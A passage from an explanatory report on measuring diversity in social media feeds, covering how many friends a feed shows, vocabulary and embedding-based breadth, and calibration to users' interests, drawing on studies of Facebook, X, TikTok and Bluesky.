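| Refreshes in the window | ASC_h, random feed with 100 friends | Turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Turnover dips because, over five refreshes, a feed that avoided all repeats could reach about 91% of Nora's friends, and a random feed falls well short. Over 20 refreshes, nearly all her friends appear despite repeats. Turnover scores are therefore comparable only over the same window, and it is safer to compare each one with a random feed's score over that window.

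A very long window is also misleading, because almost any feed will eventually show almost every friend. If Ann's posts always fill 17 of the 20 places and posts from random friends fill the other three, ASC_h is about 0.27 after ten refreshes and 0.95 after a hundred. By then Nora appears to be in touch with nearly all her friends, although Ann's posts still make up 85% of the feed.

Researchers should also record when each refresh happened. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code X published in August 2026, X can reuse a list of scored posts for three minutes. Ten refreshes in quick succession could all draw on one list and so show less turnover than ten spread over a week.

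The right period over which to count the friends someone hears from depends on which loss we want to measure. If Ben is in hospital this week, hearing from him next month does Nora little good. A month may be soon enough for keeping up with a former colleague.

### What a head count hides

If Nora sees 20 posts from four friends, her feed has the same ASC whether each friend wrote five of them or one friend wrote 17 and the others wrote one each, even though in the second case she is mostly reading one person.

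Entropy picks up the difference if it is calculated from friends' shares of the posts instead of topics' shares. To make the result easier to read, a researcher can convert it into an effective number of friends, meaning the number of equally represented friends who would give the same entropy:

```
effective number = e^H
```

H is the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms from each friend's share of the friends' posts shown. In the even split, every share is 0.25, so the effective number is 4. In the uneven split, Ann has a share of 0.85 and the other three friends have 0.05 each, so H is about 0.59 and the effective number is about 1.8.

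In *Measuring online social bubbles*, an early study to use entropy to compare how varied people's browsing is, Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 106 million clicks from the Indiana University network between 2006 and 2010. They found that people reached a narrower range of websites through social media than through search engines. The data cover what people clicked, so they can't show which posts a feed displayed or hid.

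In their examples of individual users, based on 50 links each, a search user had an entropy of 5.1 and a Twitter user 3.1. Assuming logarithms to base 2, these convert to effective numbers of about 34 and 9 websites, which make the difference much easier to grasp.

Entropy rises with the number of clicks before levelling off, so Nikolov and colleagues compared samples of equal size, with 50,000 clicks a month for all websites and 1,000 for news. Feed samples should also be equal in size, because the effective number can't exceed the number of posts. For example, a sample of 20 posts can't have an effective number above 20. A researcher who recorded more posts from one feed than from another should therefore cut the longer sample to match the shorter one.

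They checked their results with the Gini coefficient, on which 0 means equal shares, and found the same overall picture. But for friends in a feed, the coefficient depends heavily on which friends the researcher includes. If only the four friends who appear are counted, it is 0 for the 5-5-5-5 split and 0.6 for 17-1-1-1. If Nora has ten friends and the six missing ones count as zeros, the figures become 0.6 and 0.84. If the missing friends are left out, a feed in which Ann wrote all 20 posts absurdly scores 0, because she is the only person counted.

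An uneven feed may also just reflect uneven posting. If Ann posts 20 times a day and nine other friends post once each, the candidate pool has an effective number of only 3.7. A ranked feed with an effective number of 5 would then give Nora a more even mix of friends than the pool does, so studies should report the pool's effective number alongside the feed's.

### How people explain a friend's silence

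All these measures start from the feed. One can also start from each friend and measure what share of their posts appeared in the feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) did this in *“I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]”*, a study of 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois.

They built a tool called FeedVis, which collected up to a week of posts from a participant's friends and marked the ones that had appeared in the participant's feed. It then sorted friends into three classes. "Rarely shown" friends had 0–10% of their posts in the feed, "sometimes shown" friends 45–55%, and "mostly shown" friends 90–100%. (Under this rule, a friend at 30% belongs to no class.)

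FeedVis can reveal favouritism that ASC misses. For example, if Nora's feed shows two of Ann's 20 posts and the only post Ben wrote, FeedVis classes Ann as "rarely shown" and Ben as "mostly shown", while ASC counts both as friends heard from.

Before the study, 25 of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook hid any posts. Through FeedVis, 11 of them learned that they had been wrong about friends who never appeared in their feeds. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post. One had concluded that a friend with family troubles had deactivated her account. Some had believed that a friend chose not to share things with them because they weren't close.

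A head count over a long window is well suited to detecting this harm, because people drew these conclusions about friends they never saw. Nora may see less than she would like of a friend who appears once a month, but she is unlikely to think that this friend has left Facebook. The effective number would barely change if that friend's posts in her feed fell from one a month to none.

Participants could also rearrange the results, and on average they moved 43% of their friends to another class. Many wanted to see more from family members. When they judged a sample of ten shown and ten hidden posts, they switched only 17%. Eslami and colleagues take the high rate of change for friends as a sign that the software did not capture whom people wanted to hear from. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because participants chose among three classes for friends but only two for posts.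 Still, not everyone wants to hear equally from all their friends. A participant who wants to see everything her brother writes would prefer a feed with a lower effective number.

More than half of the participants came to appreciate the filtering during the study, partly because many hidden posts were exchanges between other people, such as birthday wishes. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before.

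Participants in the study who had more friends had a smaller share of the available posts in their feeds (a correlation of −0.44), as expected when a feed has limited room. One participant with over 900 friends thought they saw only about 30 of them. By the random-selection formula, a feed would show about 30 different friends in 31 posts and about 179 in 200 posts, so whether the complaint was justified depends on how many posts the participant had in mind.

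### Limits on repeated authors

X's discount for repeated authors helps to stop one person from filling the feed, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives its size. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post drops below 25%. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports the same discounts for the second and third posts in the older Twitter code. The figures fit a simple formula, inferred here from the percentages:

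```
discount for the k-th post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(k − 1)
```

A rule like this would have changed the 2016 simulation substantially. If the author-based filter scores all of Ann's posts 0.67, Fay's 0.50 and Ben's 0.33, and Ann has written five posts, she fills the first five places. With X's discounts, those places go to Ann, Fay, Ann, Ben and Fay, so Nora hears from three friends instead of one. The simulation's worst result for friends heard from came from a filter with no such limit, so it may overstate how much X's ranking reduces the number of friends people hear from.

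The limit doesn't always help Nora hear from more friends. The discount never reduces a post's score below 25% of its original value, so a friend whose posts score less than a quarter of Ann's would still come after everything Ann had written. The places the discount frees can also go to strangers. X multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, but a stranger's post with an original score of 0.9 would still have 0.675. It would rank above Ann's second post, reduced from 1 to 0.625, and Ben's first post, at 0.6. The feed would gain a new author but no additional friend, as may also have happened in the 2020 Twitter audit.

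X also favours some friends over others. It applies the same 0.75 multiplier to replies and reposts from followed accounts as to strangers' posts, but exempts followed accounts' original posts. If Nora and Ben follow each other, the predicted chance that she will reply to one of his original posts counts for four times as much as usual. This helps friends she is likely to reply to, but does little for friends whose posts she reads without replying.

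Moon (2026) reports in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that in July 2026 X began to prioritise replies from people a user follows, a change separate from its ranking of posts. A friend who appears only in replies to somebody else's post would not count towards ASC unless the researcher recorded replies as well.

Anyone who uses such settings to explain a measurement should check the date of the settings, because they can change within months. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick lists four changes between August and early December 2026 to the penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested".

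### When most posts come from strangers

Gottron and Schwagereit's simulated users received posts only from friends. Facebook and Instagram no longer work like that, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which rejected the US Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking. The court drew these figures for American users largely from internal Meta data for January 2025:

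| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | under 15% | 5% |
| Fall in the share of time on friends' content over two years | almost a quarter | more than a third |

(Another count puts friends' posts at 25% of Facebook's feed, possibly because it includes posts that friends reshared.) Meta had an interest in low figures because it argued in its defence that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube, but the court accepted the figures after a six-week trial. The figures cover friends in the everyday sense and seem to leave out Pages and other followed accounts, so the share from friends as ASC counts them is probably higher.

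When so few posts come from friends, ASC falls even if the feed treats all friends equally. Suppose Nora has 100 equally active friends. If all 20 posts in a refresh came from friends chosen at random, she would hear from about 18 of them. If only three of the 20 came from friends, as on Facebook, she would hear from about three. If Ann wrote all three, she would hear from one. The drop from 18 to three comes from giving space to strangers, and the drop from three to one comes from favouring Ann. An ASC of 0.01 doesn't show how much each contributed.

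Researchers should therefore report two numbers instead of one. The first is the share of posts that come from friends. The second is the number of friends heard from, divided by the number expected if the same number of friends' posts were chosen at random, which shows whether the feed favours some friends over others. In the last case, these are 15% and about one third.

Ranking is not necessarily the cause of a small share of friends' posts. The court found that people now post less in public and send more private messages, and that many friend lists are out of date. According to an internal Meta document, it was "almost impossible" to increase the number of friends' posts in the feed while public posting kept falling. If friends post little, a chronological feed will also show few of their posts, which is a good reason to count the friends who posted as well as the friends on the list.

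A falling ASC may also exaggerate how much contact people have lost, because some of it has moved to private messages. If Ben now sends his news to a group chat, Nora hears it without the feed. But group chats mostly connect people who already want to keep in touch, so they are less likely to replace the occasional post from someone Nora knew at school. Critics of filter bubbles worry about losing this sort of chance contact.

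On Instagram, friends' original posts make up about one in 20 posts, so a single refresh of that length contains only one on average. ASC is then about 0.01 for anyone with 100 friends, whether the feed rotates through all of them or always shows the same one. The difference only shows up over a long window. Over 100 refreshes, random selection would show Nora posts from about 63 of her 100 friends, while a feed that mostly showed the same few friends would show her posts from far fewer.

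## What the range of words in a feed shows

Nora could hear from all ten of her friends and still read only about cycling. Researchers might detect this by measuring active vocabulary (AV), the share of all words in use that appear in the posts shown, because most subjects have words of their own. Posts about bread mention yeast and ovens, and posts about elections mention ballots. A researcher can count words without knowing what interests Nora or deciding where one subject ends and the next begins.

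In the 2016 simulation, AV is almost a count of subjects, because Gottron and Schwagereit's settings make each topic rely on very few words. A new calculation from those settings gives about 31 different words in 200 words on a single topic, and about 189 in 200 words spread evenly over all 100 topics. Real subjects share far more words with each other, so AV is a weaker guide to subjects on a real service.

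### Longer posts contain more different words

A feed's size sets a ceiling on its AV, which was only 2% for a single refresh in the simulation. Even well below that ceiling, the number of different words depends on the amount of text:

```
expected different words = sum over words of  1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Here p is a word's share of the text, and n is how many words the researcher draws at random. If 1,000 words are all equally common, 200 words of text contain about 181 different ones and 400 contain about 330 (calculated here). Doubling the length of every post in Nora's feed would therefore raise her AV by 82%, even with the same mix of words.

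The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, doesn't solve the problem. It falls from 0.91 to 0.82 in the same example. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) shows the same decline in very large collections of real text, where the number of different words grows more slowly than the total.

Post length could easily differ between a ranked feed and a chronological one. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compared LinkedIn posts by the same author and found that a post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more reactions and comments. A service that ranks by predicted reactions may therefore favour long posts, which would raise AV without adding any subjects.

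As with the effective number of friends, the remedy is to compare samples of equal size. A researcher can pool all the words from each feed, draw 2,000 at random, count the different ones, and average the count over many draws. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) uses equal random samples for the same reason. Taking the first 2,000 words of each feed would be worse, because a few long posts could fill the sample.

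Another method is to plot how the count of different words grows as text is added and estimate where it would level off. *Measuring the diversity of data and metadata in digital libraries* (2023) tried this on works by the playwright Lope de Vega, and the estimates barely correlated with the length of the work. But the method is more accurate with more text, so it suits a month of posts better than a single refresh.

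The uncorrected count is still worth reporting, since someone who reads longer posts sees more words. The equal-sample count shows whether the mix of words is broader.

### Common and rare words

In a 200-word sample of a feed, a word that makes up 5% of the feed's text is almost certain to appear, while one that makes up 0.01% has a 2% chance. Small samples therefore contain mostly common words, which any two feeds are likely to share, and miss most of the rare ones.

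This can change which feed looks broader. In an invented example, feed C uses 300 words equally often. In feed D, 20 common words fill half the text and 2,000 rare ones fill the other half:

| | Feed C | Feed D |
|---|---|---|
| Different words in a sample of 200 | 146 | 117 |
| Different words in a sample of 2,000 | 300 | 807 |
| Chance that two random words match | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Feed C looks broader than feed D in the small sample and much narrower in the large one. Rankings of languages by type-token ratio also change with sample size. In *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), the ranking from 500-word samples correlated at 0.84 with the ranking from the largest samples, and the ranking from 2,000-word samples correlated at 0.94. Reporting results for several sample sizes is therefore safer. Leaving out words such as "the" and "and" also helps. If the 20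 common words in feed D were of this kind, removing them would put feed D ahead in the small sample too, by 190 to 146.

The last row of the table is Simpson's index, which *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses to measure variety in text. Yule's K is Simpson's index multiplied by 10,000, after a small correction for text length. *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024) uses K because it hardly depends on text length.

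Both measures mostly reflect the common words, so they are a poor test for lost subjects. If feed D lost half its rare words and used the rest twice as often, the chance of a match would rise only from 1.26% to 1.28%, but the count in a 2,000-word sample would fall from 807 to 652. The equal-sample count is the better choice for someone worried about losing chance encounters with unfamiliar subjects.

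### What word counts miss

Word counts do not always show which side the posts in a feed support, as with the posts about the mayoral debate. Opposing claims can even contain the same words, as in "cyclists endanger pedestrians" and "pedestrians endanger cyclists".

Word counts can also exaggerate breadth. "Bike", "bicycle" and "cycle" count as three words, although a feed that uses all three covers no more topics than a feed that uses one. Mixing languages causes a larger error. If Ben starts posting every recipe in both English and Spanish, he nearly doubles his vocabulary without sharing any more recipes. To correct for this, a researcher can count each language separately or translate everything first.

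Pictures and videos are harder to measure than text. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), a study of accounts on the social network Bluesky, counted only the text in posts with pictures, and 3.4% of posts had no text. The problem is likely to be much bigger on Instagram or TikTok, where a word count without transcripts would mostly measure captions. Software can transcribe speech and describe pictures, but its wording then affects the count.

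### Comparing topics and meanings

Sorting posts by topic solves the problem of synonyms, because posts about bikes and bicycles should end up together. It also shows which subject Nora is losing when her film posts fall from five to one, whereas a 10% fall in AV could have many causes. But the result depends on how the software divides posts into topics, and a topic called "cycling" can contain both sides of the argument about pedestrians or only one.

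Researchers can avoid fixed topics by comparing embeddings directly. These are the lists of numbers that BERTopic uses to represent the meaning of posts before it groups them. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The average over all pairs of posts gives a simple measure of breadth:

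```
breadth = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of posts shown
```

Unlike AV, this average doesn't automatically rise when the feed shows more posts. It can also detect differences within a subject. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) compared messages about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from channels on the messaging app Telegram. Messages from the same channel had an average similarity of 0.32 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 to 0.31 for messages from different channels. Sorting by topic might have put all of them under "war". However, the channels could differ in opinion, style or the events they choose to report, and the similarity scores don't show which.

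Embeddings have their own weaknesses. Two posts that disagree about a bike lane may get similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. Very short posts give unstable results, so the Bluesky researchers left out posts of fewer than five words, which were 7.8% of the total. That cutoff would have removed every post in Nora's original two feeds. Because the score is an average, a feed split between cycling and cooking could also get the same score as one with 20 loosely related posts, and only a comparison by topic would distinguish them.

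Texts can each use more varied words while becoming more similar to one another in meaning, as a natural experiment on the petition site Change.org shows. In 2023 the site gave writers in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before writers in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this gap to estimate the tool's effect. Petitions became about 50 words longer, and the variety of words within a petition rose by 6%. The average similarity between petitions, measured with embeddings, rose by 23%, from 0.24 to about 0.30.

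The two results are compatible because one describes variety within each petition and the other describes differences between petitions. Corpus and colleagues measured word variety by averaging the type-token ratio over short stretches of text, which corrects for length but can miss repetition from one text to the next. A feed that showed Nora 20 petitions making the same request would score well if each used a rich vocabulary. An equal-sample count over the whole feed would detect the repeated words, and embeddings would detect the repeated request even if each petition worded it differently.

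### Danish Facebook feeds

Bechmann and Nielbo (2018), in *Are We Exposed to the Same “News” in the News Feed?*, examined 14 days of Facebook feeds from 1,000 Danes. They counted everything in a feed as news, and treated a user as being in a filter bubble if the content of that user's feed did not overlap with other users' feeds. Fewer than 10% of users were in a bubble when they compared the sources of links, but 27.8% were when they compared the meaning of the posts.

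The 27.8% figure measures bubbles by overlap in meaning, and the 10% figure measures them by overlap in links. Two people who read about the same storm in different newspapers share a subject but no link. Two others might share one popular link and otherwise see posts about unrelated hobbies. Bruns (2018) reports in *Filter Bubbles on Danish Facebook?*, notes on a talk by Bechmann, that few users were in a bubble by both tests. The share by links also changed with the threshold for how little overlap counts as a bubble. A stricter or looser threshold for either test would change the gap between the two figures, so they don't show that feeds differ more in meaning than in links.

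This kind of bubble also differs from a narrow feed. Someone whose feed covers falconry, medieval music and tax law might have little in common with other Danes and so count as in a bubble, despite a large vocabulary. A person who sees only football would probably not count, because so many others see football too. The study therefore bears more directly on Pariser's fear that everyone would live in a separate universe than on the fear of losing variety, and it is fairly reassuring about separate universes. *Analysing Filter Bubbles in the Facebook Newsfeed*, an earlier set of notes (Bruns, 2017), describes most of the feeds as forming one large shared space of meaning.

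In the Danish study, the number of page likes, group memberships and friends best predicted who was in a bubble. Age, gender, education and area of residence did not predict it on their own. According to Bruns's 2017 notes, people with fewer friends, groups and likes were more likely to fall outside the shared space. In the 2016 simulation, the best-connected users had the narrowest feeds. These findings are compatible because the simulation measured how much of a feed matched the user's own interests, while the Danish study measured how much it matched other people's feeds.

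Part of the Danish pattern could come from differences in how much content people see. In an invented example, 1,000 links are circulating and most people see 100 of them, chosen at random. Any two of these people share ten links on average. Someone with few friends and groups who sees only 20 links shares an average of two with each of the others. If the threshold were five shared links, that person would count as being in a bubble, even though the software selected everyone's links in the same way. The same argument applies to topics. Comparing equal-sized samples from each feed would remove the effect.

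The study would be hard to repeat because Facebook has since closed the interface that researchers used to collect feeds, as *The Epistemology of the Facebook News Feed as a News Source* (2018) explains. The participants were volunteers and, by Bruns's account, slightly older and better educated than the Danish average.

### When the posts themselves change

AV can also fall because people write differently. Di Marco and colleagues analysed about 300 million English comments written on eight platforms between 1989 and early 2023. They could follow five of the platforms over several years. Later comments contained fewer different words on Facebook, Usenet and the forum site Voat, but not on Twitter or YouTube. Ranking can't explain the decline on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups that had no personalised feed.

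The type-token ratio stayed roughly level, which indicates that much of the decline came from shorter comments. But the ratio normally rises as texts get shorter, so a level ratio could hide some loss of variety. Yule's K suggests a loss, but its link with time was seven to ten times weaker on the other four platforms than on Facebook. *Language (D)evolution in the Digital Age* (Vickery, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, applied six measures to ten years of comments in four Reddit communities and found little consistent change. The differences between communities, such as those for parents and for teenagers, were clearer.

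Vocabulary can also change within a week. Desiderio, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Highly engaging events reveal semantic and temporal compression in online community discourse*, studied more than 60 million Reddit comments from 2020 and January 2021. A measure of variety in wording fell by more than 6% around the NBA finals and the start of the football season, and rose by more than 3% around the storming of the US Capitol. A researcher who recorded a ranked feed in the week of a final and a chronological feed the week after could therefore attribute to ranking a difference that the final caused.

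AI-written posts are a newer cause of change. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. Nearly all the studies in one survey, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), found that AI text has a less varied vocabulary than human text, although two found the opposite. If the usual finding holds for social media, AV will fall as people use AI more, regardless of how the feed orders posts. This prediction calls for caution because the variety within each text went up in the Change.org result.

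There is better evidence that AI makes texts more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts differed less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. These trends can't prove that AI was responsible, so the researchers also had language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The differences in complexity shrank by 21–50%, depending on the texts and the model, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. A feed full of polished posts could therefore cover as many subjects as before in a more uniform style.

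The change reaches beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) examined words that chatbots overuse, such as the equivalents of "emphasize" and "innovative". After ChatGPT's release, these words became more common in news writing in most of the languages, while comparable ordinary words did not.

Comparing equal samples from two feeds in the same week deals with most of these problems, because both feeds draw on posts from the same period. This comparison would miss a change in writing that feeds themselves had caused, since the altered posts would appear in both. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change on Bluesky, where users can choose among many feeds. They compared people who had started to like, share or otherwise engage with posts from one of three feeds with similar people who had not. The three were a news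 feed, a science feed and Blacksky, a feed centred on Black users. The first group's posts ended up closer in meaning to the feed they had chosen, by 0.19 to 0.51 standard deviations.

People chose these feeds themselves, so a growing interest in science could explain both their choice of feed and the change in their writing. Pal and colleagues also report that the first group repeated words more often, but they measure this as the share of words that repeat earlier ones, which depends on how much people write. In the example with 1,000 equally common words, that share rises from 9% to 18% when the text grows from 200 words to 400. Their evidence on meaning is therefore stronger than their evidence on vocabulary.

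## When a high share of core interests is a sign of narrowing

Gottron and Schwagereit accept that a high core-interest share (CR) "can be read in both ways", as a sign of a more relevant feed or a narrower one, but they don't suggest a level at which it becomes too high. Any such level has to depend on the user. A CR of 90% is slightly low for someone who reads about football 95% of the time, but probably too high for someone with a dozen interests.

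### Matching the user's own mix

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) offers a standard that takes this into account. A list of recommendations is calibrated if it reflects a user's interests in their actual proportions. If Omar's interests are 70% football and 30% cooking, a calibrated feed of 20 posts would show him 14 about football and 6 about cooking.

A ranked feed can easily show him 20 football posts and no cooking posts. If the software has only those two percentages to work from, football is the best prediction for every place, and it is right 70% of the time. Filling the places at random in the proportions 70 to 30 would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Software designed only to predict correctly will therefore drop cooking, although Omar hasn't lost interest in it.

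Knowing more about each item doesn't necessarily prevent narrowing. In the film data that Steck used, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. Someone who prefers romance to action by 70 to 30 is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance. The tenth romance film is therefore more likely to be watched than the most popular action film, so the top ten are all romances.

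CR would not show this narrowing. Football makes up only 70% of Omar's interests, and core topics must cover at least 80%, so cooking counts as core too. The calibrated feed and the all-football feed therefore both have a CR of 100%. If his interests were 85% football and 15% cooking, only football would be core, and CR would be 85% for a calibrated feed and 100% for an all-football one.

Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, replacing the topic shares at one refresh with the user's mix and those at the next with the feed's. To avoid dividing by zero when a topic is missing, Steck blends 1% of the user's mix into the feed's. Omar's 14–6 feed scores 0, a 17–3 feed scores 0.07 and the 20–0 feed scores 1.13. Losing the last three cooking posts raises the score far more than losing the first three, so the measure suits anyone worried about a subject disappearing altogether.

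Steck found the same crowding out in real data, with a recommender trained on about 10 million film viewings. Among the tenth of users with the worst calibration, documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched and almost none of their top 50 recommendations. Re-ranking the lists cut average miscalibration in the top ten from 0.68 to 0.47, and the recommender still found about 21% of the films people went on to watch. Reducing miscalibration further, to 0.05, lowered that share to 9%.

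Calibration and accuracy conflict less if people can use only part of a list. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) reworks Steck's example for a user who will watch just one film. Another romance adds little to a list that already has several, while an action film gives the user something to watch on evenings when they want action. The best list therefore has roughly the 70–30 mix. This argument fits a film service better than a social feed, where people read many posts in a row.

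A calibrated feed can still be a bubble, as Steck acknowledges, because a subject Omar has never read about has a target share of zero. Steck proposes mixing a small share of every subject into the target. If a tenth of Omar's target were spread evenly over ten subjects, including football and cooking, a feed of 20 would have about 13 football posts, five or six cooking posts and one or two on other subjects.

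Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) surveyed 53 papers in *Calibrated Recommendations*, which has the same title as Steck's paper. They add that calibration can even reduce variety for people whose history covers a single subject. They also found little evidence on how people respond to calibration. Only five of the papers involved human participants, and the only field test matched the popularity of recommended items, not their subjects, to users' tastes.

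### What this means for the simulation

The 2016 results look less alarming when judged by calibration, a comparison the paper does not make. An agent's core topics make up at least 80% of its interests by construction, and average CR never rose above 73%. So, on average, the filters did not give agents a higher share of core topics than the agents' own interests contained.

The best-connected agents had a CR of about 87%, which is above 80% but still lower than that of a feed resembling their own writing. CR counts messages, and agents classed more than 90% of their own messages as core, so such a feed would have a CR above 90%.

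The same results look more worrying when compared with what the agents' friends wrote. Only 5–20% of a random other agent's messages counted as core, so an average CR of 73% means that the filter removed most of what friends wrote about anything else. The purpose of the feed determines which comparison matters more. Omar's own mix of interests is a sensible target if he opens an app to read about his hobbies, but even a feed that matches it perfectly fails if he wants to find out what his friends are doing.

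### When the feed shapes the interests

Outside a simulation, researchers usually have to infer people's interests from what they like or watch. Those choices depend on what the feed has already shown them, so CR can be circular.

In this invented example, Leila begins with three main interests. Each month, a researcher works out her core topics again from the posts she has reacted to, and she reacts to subjects in the proportions in which the feed shows them:

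| Posts out of 20 | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Cooking | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Film | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other subjects, one post each | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Core topics, updated monthly | football, cooking, film | football, cooking | football |
| CR with the updated core | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| CR with January's core | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Effective number of subjects | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

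Leila's core shrinks from three topics to one while her CR stays at 80%. It couldn't have fallen lower, because the researcher defined the core as the topics that cover 80% of her reactions, and her reactions have the same mix of topics as the feed. The effective number of subjects, calculated in the same way as the effective number of friends, shows the loss of topics because it doesn't depend on an estimate of her interests.

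The interests themselves may also have changed. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), one simulated user started out interested in history. After watching a video about Soviet leaders, the simulated user skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders. A researcher who compared the feed with this user's updated interests would see a good match and miss that the feed had helped to narrow those interests.

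### Fixing the core, updating it or asking

Keeping Leila's core as it was in January removes the circularity, but CR then rises only from 80% to 90%, which understates how much she has lost. A fixed core is better for detecting a feed's drift to a new subject. If 16 of the 20 posts in March had been about poker, CR would have dropped to 20% at most with the January core, but stayed at 80% with an updated core.

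The main objection to a fixed core is that people's interests change, perhaps very quickly. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, studied TikTok viewing histories that 100 people downloaded and donated. They used a vision-language model to represent each video as a list of numbers, then grouped the videos into 100 clusters of similar content, such as street interviews or make-up tutorials. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on five clusters, though TikTok showed them videos from about 52. But the top five changed from day to day, and a person's top five over about six months took up only 22% of their viewing time.

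A researcher could therefore report that the average donor's five main interests fill half the feed if they are chosen for a single day, or a fifth if they are chosen for half a year. Part of this difference is due to chance. A new calculation shows that if a feed drew 20 posts at random from ten equally common subjects, that day's five most common subjects would account for about three quarters of the posts, while any five subjects chosen in advance would average half. Choosing the core interests on one day and measuring CR on the next would remove this bias.

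Updating the core suits a different purpose, checking whether the feed still serves the user's current tastes. But according to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, calibration methods typically use a person's whole history and adapt little to recent changes, so a subject someone gave up years ago can still take up its old share of the list.

The remaining option is to ask people what they want to see, ideally by having them divide 20 imaginary posts among subjects. This gives proportions as well as a list, and it can reveal interests that the feed never shows. When Eslami and colleagues asked Facebook users which friends they wanted to hear from, the answers differed considerably from what the software had chosen. But people may name interests they wish they had, and a feed can influence what they say as well as what they click. Asking them before they join a platform, or when they first take part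 in a study, reduces the feed's influence on their answers.

A high share is also clearly a failure when people have said they no longer want the subject. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well TikTok responds to such requests. Each test account searched for one subject, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest. The subject took up 44.5% of the feed for both cooking and sports betting, and 38% for fitness. In accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the others.

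The researchers then copied the viewing history of a cooking account to several new accounts, so that they could change one habit at a time. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and under 5% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested", an option that TikTok hides in a menu. In a longer test, some accounts began watching cooking videos again after rejecting them for 200 videos. Cooking came back in all five runs where the accounts had only skipped it, and in two of the five where they had marked it "Not Interested". A person who gives in once or twice might therefore see an old interest return, and an updated core would count it as current.

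### How much of TikTok's feed follows known interests

The best estimate for real people comes from Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*. They examined the first 1,000 videos in the donated histories of 220 TikTok users. They counted a video as chosen from a user's known interests if it was linked to something the user had done before. For example, a video counted if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the user had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end.

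Slightly more than half the videos met one of these conditions. Some could have done so by coincidence, so the researchers also shuffled videos between users and found that 20% of the shuffled videos still qualified. They concluded that TikTok chose between 30% and 50% of the videos based on known interests. If a fifth of the videos not chosen this way qualified by chance, the share chosen from known interests would be around 40% (this report's calculation).

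This share differs from CR because one liked video about falconry is enough for later falconry videos to count, even if falconry is a minor interest. The method is also partly circular, since it infers interests from reactions to videos that TikTok selected. Still, the result suggests that about half of what new users saw had no obvious connection to what they had liked before, so their feeds probably didn't show only their favourite subjects.

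Test accounts avoid the circularity because researchers assign their interests, as in the 2016 simulation. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran accounts with an interest in gaming, food or both for about a week each. The accounts liked and rewatched every matching video and followed its creator. Matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming accounts, 52% for food accounts and 67% for accounts with both interests.

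By that last figure, an account with two interests did as well as one with only gaming as an interest. But the first account's feed was about 49% gaming and 18% food. The account had responded to both in the same way, so a calibrated feed would have had equal shares. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be easier for the software to recognise, or that the platform may have more of them. The result resembles the crowding out that Steck described, and it would not show up in CR because both subjects are core interests.

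### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Real people like, rewatch and follow only some of what interests them. Among the donors in the 2024 study, even the quarter with the most personalised feeds liked only 14% of the videos they saw. Baumann and colleagues' automated accounts therefore sent TikTok an unusually clear signal, and 67% is probably more than most people would get. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), an earlier study of donated histories, argues for using real people's data because automated accounts lack the "authenticity and diversity" of real ones.

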